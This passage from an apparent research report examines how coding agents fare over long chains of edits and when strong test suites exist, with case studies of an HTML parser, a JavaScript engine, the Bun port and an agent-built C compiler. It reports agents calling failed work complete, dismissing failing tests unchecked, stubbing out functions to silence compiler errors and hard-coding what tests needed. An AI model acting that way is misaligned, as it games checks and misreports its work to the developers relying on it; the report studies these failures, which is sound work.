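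In *FeatureArc*, agents' performance showed no downward trend in later stages as long as all the earlier ones had succeeded. If bad structure were the main problem, it should have declined even then. Together with the small difference between agent and human code in the Amazon experiment, this suggests that uncaught faults do more damage than poor structure over a few dozen requests. This is weaker evidence about a large system after several years. Half of the Amazon projects had fewer than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began.

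### What agents notice

An agent could limit the damage by finding its earlier mistake while working on the next request. In *FeatureArc*, agents missed the earlier mistake in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. When they did notice it, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases. Wang and colleagues used three language models to label this behaviour, and a human reviewer who had not seen the labels agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled stages.

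The agents mostly ran tests they had written themselves, and passing those tests barely predicted whether the code was correct. About 74% of stages ended with the agent's tests passing. Of those, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. After a failed stage, a passing result was right only 24.5% of the time, because the agent often based its new tests on the same wrong assumption as its code.

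Failing tests didn't help much either. Agents finished 367 stages with a test still failing, and in 321 of them they dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. They could have checked this by running the test on the code they started from, but did so in only 23 of those cases.

A developer who reads the agent's final report will often miss the problem too. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without mentioning any shortcoming. In another 26%, they named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37%.

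Two runs suggest why the checks fell short. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages, and it passed every public test while sizing one kind of element incorrectly. The public tests had only 2 cases of that kind, compared with 22 in the hidden suite. On another task, Claude Opus 5.5 found bugs in its own code by building and running an existing conformance suite for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Each example is a single run, but Zeng and colleagues report more generally that successful runs tended to compare the program with something independent of the agent's own expectations.

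Asking a second agent to review the code is not a reliable way to catch faults. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of implementations, one correct and one faulty, and had them judge each one separately. The models could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

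### When agents learn that something failed

If missing feedback is part of the cause, restoring it should help, and in an experiment by Cuadron and Gupta it did. When a request failed its hidden tests, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 points, and the gain was statistically clear for seven of the ten.

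The extra attempt doesn't explain this, because a fresh start on the same code without the message made no difference. Once an agent had repaired a fault, it failed its next request no more often than if the fault had never existed. More specific feedback worked better. For two models, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as saying three times only that something was wrong.

Repairs raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points, because an agent that knows only that its work is wrong may change code that was right. False alarms did less harm than might be expected, as completion fell by at most 2 points when the researchers rejected one in ten correct submissions at random.

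They also tested the effect of visibility more directly by leaving the tests for earlier requests in the repository, where the agent could run them. Success rates on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Only part of this gain comes from catching breakage, because the tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on. Each run started from code that had passed and covered only one further request. Running whole chains with and without a visible suite would be more informative, particularly if the experiment also measured erosion.

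*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studthe effect of giving agents test results after every round. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an old version of a Python project and try to bring it up to a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. An outside program runs the later version's tests. One agent, the architect, reads the failures and writes up to five requirements. A second, the programmer, changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Neither agent may run or change the tests. The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

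The benchmark scores each round by how much of the gap in passing tests the agents have closed. If the old version passes 50 tests and the later version passes 100, a program that passes 75 scores 0.5. A program that falls below the starting point gets a negative score, so passing 40 scores −10/50, or −0.2. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

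Here aᵢ is the score in round i, and setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. For a run that scores 0.5 and then −0.2, EvoScore is 0.15 when γ is 1 and 0.03 when γ is 2. The weighting is meant to make an agent lose more from the later trouble its early shortcuts cause than it gained from taking them.

EvoScore can hide regressions, because a round that fixes ten tests and breaks five counts as progress. Chen and colleagues therefore counted the tasks in which no passing test ever broke. For most of the 20 models, fewer than a quarter of tasks met this standard, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded half. Feedback did not prevent regressions, but they were not silent, because the architect saw any newly failing test in the next round. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to establish a trend.

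The same study supports the finding that agents' code has structural problems. On the tasks they solved, all 20 models produced code that scored worse than the human version on the maintainability index, which combines measures of complexity and size. But 15 of them scored better than the humans on a style-convention checker, so their code looked tidy on the surface.

Regressions look much rarer in *FeatureArc*. Of the runs in which every stage had delivered its new behaviour, only 7.3% had lost some of it by the end. In the Amazon experiment, a passing test broke at some point in 23% to 43% of runs. Most of the difference could come from the length of the runs and how breaks were counted. The Amazon runs had 20 requests each, so their rate corresponds to between 1.3% and 2.8% per request. The *FeatureArc* runs averaged 3.6 stages, and the 7.3% leaves out any break that an agent later repaired.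 New features also broke old ones in an agent-built C compiler.

### How small risks add up

Even a rate of a few percent per request adds up over many requests. Suppose each edit breaks something with probability p, and the checks catch a share c of the breaks. The chance that an edit causes a silent break is s = p(1 − c), and the chance of at least one silent break in n edits is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table shows the result for 50 edits if one edit in ten breaks something.

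| Share of breaks that the checks catch | Chance of a silent break per edit | Chance of at least one in 50 edits | Average number in 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 99.5% | 5 |
| 55% | 4.5% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 |

If checks catch 55% of breaks, the chance of at least one silent break passes 50% at the 16th edit, compared with the 139th if they catch 95%. Halving the share of breaks that the checks miss reduces silent breaks as much as halving the number the agent makes, so a team can improve either its test suite or its agent.

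The 10% and the catch rates are invented, but the second row is close to what agents do when left alone. In the Amazon experiment, agents submitted faulty work on 3% to 6% of requests. If those failures were independent, 29% to 54% of 20-request chains would have no failures, and the observed range was 28% to 56%. At the same rates, the chance of at least one failure over 50 requests would be 78% to 95%. These failures include features that never worked and old behaviour that broke.

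Failures aren't independent after the first, since the odds of failing roughly doubled with each further unrepaired mistake. This doesn't change the chance of at least one silent break, which depends only on the edits made while the code is still sound. But it raises the average number of faults, so the last column is probably too low for the upper rows. The calculation also assumes that every edit is equally risky and that nobody finds the fault later by using the program.

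### Evidence from real projects

In real projects, people use the programs, review changes and fix what they find, so the code could degrade more slowly than in a benchmark. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares 806 open-source repositories before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and uses other repositories as a control group. The researchers concluded that adoption increased development speed in the short term and code complexity in the long term. The complexity result agrees with the benchmark results on structure, but the evidence for causation is weaker than an experiment's. Projects that choose Cursor may differ from those that don't, and the researchers dated adoption by when Cursor's configuration files appeared, which doesn't identify the code that the agent wrote.

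Other studies follow individual changes. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, but fair comparisons need human and agent work from the same projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) applies that requirement and a few others, which leaves 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, 1,327 of them from people. The choice of which lines to count also matters, because 205,180 of the 854,139 added lines in an earlier version of the sample were in generated files or copies of outside libraries, which developers don't maintain in the usual way. AIDev also identifies agents by traces such as bot accounts and co-author lines, so code that a person pasted from an agent can count as human.

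Earlier work described in *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that projects removed agents' code about as often as human code. The hazard ratio, which compares the two removal rates, was 1.11, a difference that chance could explain. Agents' code needed more corrections, and agents' pull requests were more likely than human ones to have a follow-up fix within 30 days, though only 3.68% of them did. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a compatible analysis by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but that more of their changes were repairs than adaptations to new needs.

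A low rate of change is ambiguous evidence, because developers may leave code alone when it works, when they find it hard to modify, or when they haven't noticed that it is wrong. Problems can persist even when a tool can report them. Another study cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 22.7% of the static-analysis issues that agents introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Faults that no tool reports are harder to count, because they enter these datasets only after somebody has found and fixed them.

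## What have agents built when a strong test suite already existed?

In the benchmarks of repeated edits, agents mostly worked without seeing the tests that graded them, but other agents have started with large test suites that people had spent years writing. In 2025 and 2026, these agents wrote an HTML parser, part of a browser's JavaScript engine, a C compiler, and a new version of a widely used JavaScript runtime. Each program passes all or nearly all of the tests in its main suites. In all but the JavaScript engine, people then found faults that the tests had missed. The engine's new code had to produce exactly the same output as the old code, and the developers reported no regressions.

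| Program | What agents wrote | Main oracle | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustHTML (December 2025) | About 3,000 lines of Python | Conformance tests for HTML | A couple of months of spare time | Not reported |
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine (February 2026) | About 25,000 lines of Rust | The old C++ version and 65,359 tests | Two weeks | Not reported |
| Claude's C compiler (February 2026) | About 100,000 lines of Rust | Compiler test suites, existing C programs and GCC | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
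| Bun (May 2026) | Over a million lines of Rust | The project's own test suite | 11 days | About $165,000 |

### An HTML parser built against a conformance suite

A conformance suite is a set of tests that can check any implementation of a standard. Willison (2026) argues that such suites let agents take on projects they otherwise couldn't. The expected answers come from the standard, so an agent can't simply copy its own mistakes into them.

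The HTML standard specifies the tree of elements that a browser must build from any page, however badly written. One test in the html5lib suite, which browser makers use, has the input `<b><p></b></i>`. The bold tag closes inside a paragraph that is still open, and an italic tag closes without having opened. The correct result is an empty bold element followed by a paragraph containing a second bold element. Few programmers would guess this, and an agent checking its own reasoning would probably also miss it.

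*How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* describes how Emil Stenström used agents to write a parser that passes these tests. The first version began by passing fewer than 1% of them. The agent raised this to about 30% and eventually to 100%, helped by the release of a better model. That version was slower than existing parsers, so Stenström threw it away and had the agent start again with a fast Rust parser as a reference. The second version also began below 1% and reached 100%. Stenström chose the structure of the code, reviewed the changes and made every commit, but doesn't claim to understand the parsing algorithm.

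Few parsers pass every test in this suite. JustHTML's documentation compares parsers on 1,743 of the cases. The suite's reference parser passes 86% of them, and selectolax is the only parser besides JustHTML that passes them all.

The tests still missed faults. Once they all passed, Stenström measured coverage and found large parts of the code that no test ran. The agent deleted those parts on the assumption that the tests covered everything important, which cut one component from 786 lines to 453. Stenström then worried that too much had been removed and asked for a fuzzer, a program that generates random input to try to break another program. The fuzzer broke the parser, which still passed every conformance test. It isn't clear whether the deletions caused these faults.

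The agent fixed each one and added a test for it, and the parser then handled 3 million generated pages without crashing. This fuzzer has a weak oracle, because it detects crashes and hangs but doesn't check whether the parser built the right tree. The conformance suite checks the tree but not the error messages, and JustHTML reports only a small set of the errors that a page may contain.

### A JavaScript engine with an older version to copy

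Ladybird is a web browser under development whose JavaScript engine was written in C++. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate the engine's front end into Rust. The front end reads JavaScript, builds a tree representing its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the instructions the rest of the engine executes.

Kling, the project's founder, required the Rust code to produce the same trees and bytecode as the C++ code, byte for byte. This is stricter than comparing what a JavaScript program prints, because two different sets of instructions can print the same thing on one input and different things on another. Nobody had to write expected answers, because the C++ output served as the reference. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side, which made every script on the pages he visited a test.

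The new code caused no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the JavaScript conformance suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. The engine may still fail tests that the original failed, because a faithful copy reproduces the original's bugs. Comparing the two versions also can't reveal a bug that they share.

Kling decided what to translate, in what order, and what the result should look like, and directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Different models then reviewed the work over several rounds. Kling estimates that the same work would have taken multiple months by hand.

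Because of the strict requirement, the Rust version also imitates details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns registers. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the project is ready to retire the old code. The project will then lose the exact comparison, unless somebody keeps the old version for testing. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default in February but let users switch back or run both together. That month, the project also began running test262 on every pull request.

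### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and a tool for combining source files. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025 and supplied the model, so the account comes from an interested party.

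The Zig version had many memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 assertions.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 source files, up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. One instance translated a file, two others reviewed the result, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translating instance's reasoning, and were told to find out why the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled without an error but would have freed the same memory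 twice.

At first nothing ran, and the agents used about 16,000 compiler errors as their task list. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty stubs, which still compile, so compilation was too weak a check at this stage. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped using such workarounds within hours.

Passing the test suite was harder. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner, who checked by hand that the tests were running before merging the code, reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

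By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A simplified version of one such line is:

```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(list, file) == expected_position);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks its position. The equivalent Zig code adds the file in every build. In Rust, the builds that users receive omit `debug_assert!` and the call to `add_file` inside it. Live reloading of web pages therefore broke for some users but worked in the developers' debug builds.

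Another regression appeared only in very large projects. An agent had set a block size to 64 instead of 2,048 as a temporary value, and said so in a comment. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but a test would have needed hundreds of thousands of names to trigger the failure.

Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a report of a different kind of fault. In code that Rust is supposed to guarantee is safe, a function could leave references to memory the program no longer owned, but only under specific patterns of use. Bun has since begun running part of its code under Miri, a tool that detects such errors.

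Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million lines of unreviewed code when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Bun's developers, but the objection is a good one, because a suite that passed despite memory errors in the Zig code can't rule them out in the Rust code.

Agents reviewed every line and Sumner read many of them, so "unreviewed" is too strong, although no person read them all. Bun also relies on Rust's compiler to rule out errors that the tests can't detect, but about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler permits operations it can't verify. Bun later added continuous fuzzing of its parsers, which led to about 15 fixes in 100 billion runs.

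Some evidence from outside the test suite favours the port. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. The Zig version used more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code.

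The first stable release followed on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project now runs 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older runtime Bun aims to be compatible with. Two weeks later, version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, at least 15 of which Bun described as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a timeout of four seconds or less could stop early, and some responses could lose their final part. Bun doesn't say which regressions came from the port, and some probably came from the release's many new features.

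Agents have continued to do most of the work on Bun. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* quotes an August post in which Sumner said that most of Bun's pull requests came from Claude prompting Claude. Piirainen, the longtime Bun user who wrote the piece, was worried by more than 5,000 open pull requests and repeated release delays. In October, the project added a TypeScript type checker, ported from an existing one, that passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests, according to Sumner (2026) in *Bun v1.4.3*.

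### A C compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that started from scratch, whereas the agents that ported Bun had a working program to translate. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, to write a C compiler that could compile Linux. A C compiler turns C source code into instructions for a processor.

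Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated copy of the working environment. It claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, changed the code, merged the other agents' changes and submitted its own. A new session then began, with only the notes in the project carried over from the last one. No agent directed the others. Over two weeks, the team used nearly 2,000 sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens.

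Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built existing C programs, and added tests when he noticed a new kind of mistake. He did this because agents will solve the wrong problem if the check on their work isn't nearly perfect.

Carlini also adapted the test program to the agents. It printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file, so that the output didn't fill the model's working memory. A fast option ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise a regression, but different agents got different samples. If the samples are independent, 16 samples of 10% have an 81% chance of including any given test (1 − 0.9¹⁶), while 16 samples of 1% have a 15% chance. Fast runs could therefore miss a regression for some time, particularly with the 1% samples.

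#### Using GCC to locate faults

Dividing the work was easy while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the SQLite database. They could no longer divide the work this way when they reached the Linux kernel, which is a single program made from thousands of files. A fault in any of those files can stop the kernel from working. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

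Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. Files that GCC compiles can be combined with files from another compiler, which allows a search for the fault:

1. Compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. Run the resulting kernel. If it works, look for the fault in other files.
3. If it fails, recompile some of the suspect files with GCC and try again, until few enough remain to find the fault.

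If the new compiler made a mistake in one of 1,024 files, recompiling half of the suspects each time would find that file in ten rounds. The agents started from different random selections, so they tended to find different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, and finding those pairs also required delta debugging, which systematically shrinks a failing combination.

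In this search, GCC provided parts that were known to work rather than expected answers, so a failure had to come from the other parts. This method requires a trusted program that does the same job, which most new software doesn't have.

#### Why stricter CI came late

Near the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with a CI pipeline and stricter enforcement so that new commits could not break working code. Until then, the agents could run the tests, but nothing reliably stopped them from submitting a regression. The problem may have become serious only later because a young compiler has fewer working features to break.

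Carlini gives no regression rates from before and after the change, so its effect is hard to judge. Attempts to remove the compiler's last limitations still often broke something else. A CI gate can reject such edits, but the agent still has to find better ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

The finished compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as PostgreSQL, Redis and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including a deliberately difficult one from GCC's developers. But its code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors exceeded 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for that stage. The programs it compiles also run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation turned off.

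### What outsiders found in the compiler

The worst error a compiler can make is a miscompilation, where it reports no problem but the resulting program does the wrong thing. Regehr (2026) looked for these with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from Regehr's research group that generate random C programs. YARPGen computes what each program should print, but Csmith doesn't, so testers compile Csmith's programs with two compilers and compare the results, a form of differential testing.

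Claude's compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but someone reported that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr then found more failures with YARPGen and reduced each failing program to a few lines. One reduced program does little more than divide a number by three and print the result.

Regehr gave the reduced programs to Codex and asked it to fix each bug and add a regression test. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith ran without a miscompilation. If these are independent samples, the remaining failure rate for each tool's programs is below about 0.0015% with 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). These runs didn't test features of C that the tools don't generate.

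Codex went badly wrong once, on a reduced program whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, so there was no right answer. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. The other fixes worked, but he didn't study their quality further.

The original test suites had missed basic errors, which Regehr compares to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully. But 11 fixes were enough to show that the compiler wasn't too specialised for its tests to be repaired, at least for the part of C that the tools cover.

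Compilers written by people also fail this kind of test. Yang, Chen and colleagues used Csmith for three years and reported more than 325 bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point. But Regehr says that most bugs in mature compilers are in their optimisers, which transform code in complicated ways, whereas Claude's compiler made simple mistakes and hardly optimises at all.

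Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, is more doubtful that the compiler works beyond its tests. Lattner, who led the creation of the LLVM and Clang compilers, read the source code and found design choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. The most serious involved system headers, the files that tell a C program which functions and types its system provides. The compiler appeared to hard-code the parts its tests needed instead of processing these files, which are harder to read than ordinary code. Valid C programs that need anything else may then fail.

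Lattner's finding is compatible with Regehr's. Random programs mostly test the language itself, such as arithmetic and type conversions, so they would rarely expose a weakness in handling system headers.

Neither tool checks whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, an engineer who had written several commercial compilers tested the compiler with examples from a book on the C standard. It handled many obscure features correctly but accepted some invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. The engineer suggests that the model had learned mostly from code that compiles. Tests made only of valid programs would also miss this fault, because a compiler can pass them without rejecting anything. The compiler's source code also included a standard optimisation, but the compiler did not perform it in any of a few trials.

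### How far the cases generalise

These four projects show what agents can do with a strong suite, but not how much of the success was due to the suite, because nobody gave the same agents the same task without one. The agents also had other help. In the Ladybird and Bun projects, they had complete programs to translate, and Stenström's agent consulted an existing parser. Carlini's agents had no access to GCC's source code, but Lattner believes that GCC and LLVM were in the model's training data and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them.

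The result also depended on the model, because a good test suite doesn't compensate for a model too weak to use it. Carlini had set earlier models the same task, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites. That compiler still couldn't build any large real program, but the one Opus 4.6 wrote a few months later could.

Published accounts are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to write about a project that worked. The main accounts come from the people who ran the projects, two of whom work for the company that sells the agent. Their estimates of the work saved are informed guesses. Sumner believes Bun's port would have taken three engineers about a year, but also says they would never have done it by hand.

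The reported price was about 20 cents per line for Carlini's compiler and about 16 cents for Bun's port. Those figures exclude the time of the people in charge and the years of work that went into the tests. A typical company's billing system also lacks the detailed public standards and large shared test suites that exist for HTML, JavaScript and C.

Cursor had less success with a web browser in January 2026. Hundreds of its agents spent about a week writing more than a million lines of code. The repository contained the written web standards, and another agent judged when the work was complete. When Cursor announced the browser, its CI was failing and it had no build instructions. The developers soon added instructions, and Willison could then open real pages, though their layout had visible errors. A browser is harder to build than a parser, so this isn't a fair comparison between projects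 with and without binding tests.

### When the oracle is a proof checker

Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case of a strong oracle. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier results, so there are no untested inputs on which a mistake could go unnoticed. Compilers benefit too. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a 2011 report by Csmith's creators that CompCert, a compiler with machine-checked proofs, was the only one in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time spent trying.

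Agents can now write very large proofs of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean would also accept a valid proof of only the n = 3 case, which mathematicians proved centuries ago. People therefore still have to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that the agents proved the right theorem.

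## How much can a passing test suite miss?

Unlike a proof checker, an ordinary test suite leaves most inputs untested. In audits of one well-known benchmark, roughly 8% to 20% of the patches that had passed its tests failed a more thorough check. The share of wrong results can be far higher when a task is hard for an agent and the agent retries until the tests pass. Coverage, the most familiar measure of a test suite, is a poor indicator of how much the suite misses.

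### Coverage and fault detection

Low coverage is a reliable warning, but high coverage is harder to interpret. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs. They made 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from each program's developer-written tests, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on). They then measured each suite's coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

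Suites with higher coverage usually killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed fell. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rank the suites identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

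Stricter kinds of coverage were no better. One requires tests for every combination of conditions at a decision point, and US aviation rules require something similar for the most critical aircraft software. This stricter coverage ranked the suites almost exactly as simple statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should use coverage to find under-tested code but not as a target.

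The researchers assumed that any mutant a program's full suite missed behaved just like the original program, so they left it out. This removed up to 35% of a program's mutants. The study therefore can't show how coverage relates to faults that all of the developers' tests miss, the ones that make a passing suite misleading.

Holmes later co-wrote a paper that criticised the comparison by size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, not to reach a chosen number of tests. Because coverage and size rise together, holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation with coverage. An earlier study of 250 Java projects, which compared whole projects instead of random subsets of one project's tests, had found a strong correlation.

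Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real bugs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran new code. These suites were more likely to expose the bug than random suites of the same size. Until coverage stopped rising, this method worked at least as well as keeping only tests that killed new mutants. After that point, mutants could still identify useful tests, but coverage could not. The researchers also shrank suites that had detected a bug. Most of the smaller suites that killed the same mutants as before still detected it, but suites that preserved only coverage did so much less often.

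Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to add the next test, but once coverage is high, it doesn't reliably show what the suite misses.

### What a run of passing tests shows

Under strict conditions, passing tests do limit how often a program can fail. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs that people give it, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently and at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

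(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 such tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests.

Few suites meet these conditions, because developers choose their tests. The simplified `split_bill`, which drops left-over cents, is wrong for about two thirds of the bills that three people split. Ten bills drawn at random would almost certainly expose the error, since the chance of all ten dividing evenly is about 1 in 59,000. But a developer could write 300 tests that all pass by choosing round totals that divide evenly by three, such as 90 and 300. The formula would then put the failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is about 67%.

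Automated test generators don't draw independent samples either. Chen and colleagues note that most of them build new tests from earlier ones, partly because independent random tests had been poor at finding faults. Carefully chosen tests are often better at finding them. A developer who thinks of splitting 100 cents three ways needs only one test to find the missing cent. But the number of such tests that pass doesn't measure how often the program fails.

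The formula also assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the tests. An agent that edits its code until the suite passes will get a perfect score no matter how often the code fails on other inputs. If the agent learns only that a version failed, and submits up to 20 versions, a bad version is up to 20 times as likely to pass, and the bound doubles to about 6/n. If the agent also sees the inputs and expected answers, it can fit the code to them, and no simple bound applies.

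Drawing fresh tests after the agent has finished restores the original bound until the agent uses their results to revise the code. The bound also applies only to the population the tests were sampled from. Regehr's random C programs, for example, represent the output of two generators rather than the code programmers write.

### When an agent retries until the suite passes

Let c be the chance that one attempt produces correct code that passes, and w the chance that it produces wrong code that passes. Any other attempt fails, and the agent tries again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the agent ends with correct code is:

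c + (1 − c − w)c + (1 − c − w)²c + … = c / (c + w)

The strong suite in the earlier example passed 99% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Its value depends heavily on how hard the task is for the agent:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are correct | 60% | 5% |
| c | 0.594 | 0.0495 |
| w | 0.040 | 0.095 |
| Average number of attempts before a pass | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing results that are correct | 94% | 34% |

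On the hard task, so many drafts are wrong that the 10% of wrong drafts that pass the suite outnumber the correct ones. A pass would be as trustworthy as on the easy task only if the suite passed no more than about one wrong draft in 300.

Retrying also hides failures from the developer. If an agent makes one attempt at each of 1,000 hard tasks, about 50 results pass and are correct, 95 pass and are wrong, and 855 visibly fail. If it retries every task until the suite passes, 343 results are correct, 657 are wrong, and none visibly fail. Retrying completes 293 more tasks correctly, but it also turns 562 visible failures into silent ones.

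The number of attempts is therefore worth recording. Suppose half of a team's tasks are easy and half are hard, and nobody knows which. A result that passes on the first attempt has an 83% chance of being correct, but one that first passes on the fifth has a 42% chance, because a task that took five attempts is probably hard.

Real attempts aren't independent. A strong model that reads the failure message may fix the actual mistake, which raises c. It may also add a special case for the failing input, either by accident or deliberately to game the suite, which raises w. An agent that misreads the task in the same way every time will usually write the same wrong program. If the suite rejects that program, retrying won't produce a correct program or a silent fault.

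### Program repair before coding agents

Researchers encountered this problem in automated program repair, where a tool generates many possible patches for a bug and keeps one that passes the tests. They call such a patch "plausible", to distinguish it from a correct one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence from those early tools to today's agents.

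In 2015, Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier repair experiments had reported as successful. Some did not produce the results the tests were meant to check, and others passed the tests but broke the program in other ways. The problems came partly from the software that ran the tests. Some of it checked only a weak proxy for the program's output, and in experiments on PHP, the patched interpreter was used to help determine whether its own tests passed.

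The same year, Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to guide repairs to small programs and a separate, independently written set to judge the results. Tools given stronger guiding tests produced patches that did better on the separate set. Patches by novice programmers also overfitted, meaning they worked on the guiding tests but not in general. Making the patches as small as possible didn't eliminate overfitting.

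Long and Rinard counted the patches that two repair tools could reach and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools could consider more kinds of patch, they found fewer correct repairs because they tended to accept a wrong patch first. Wu and colleagues caution that these ratios are specific to the tools of the time. A language model proposes likely fixes instead of searching through mechanical edits, so correct patches are much more common among its proposals. But the chance that a passing patch is correct still depends on how many wrong patches also pass.

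### Audits of SWE-bench with stronger tests

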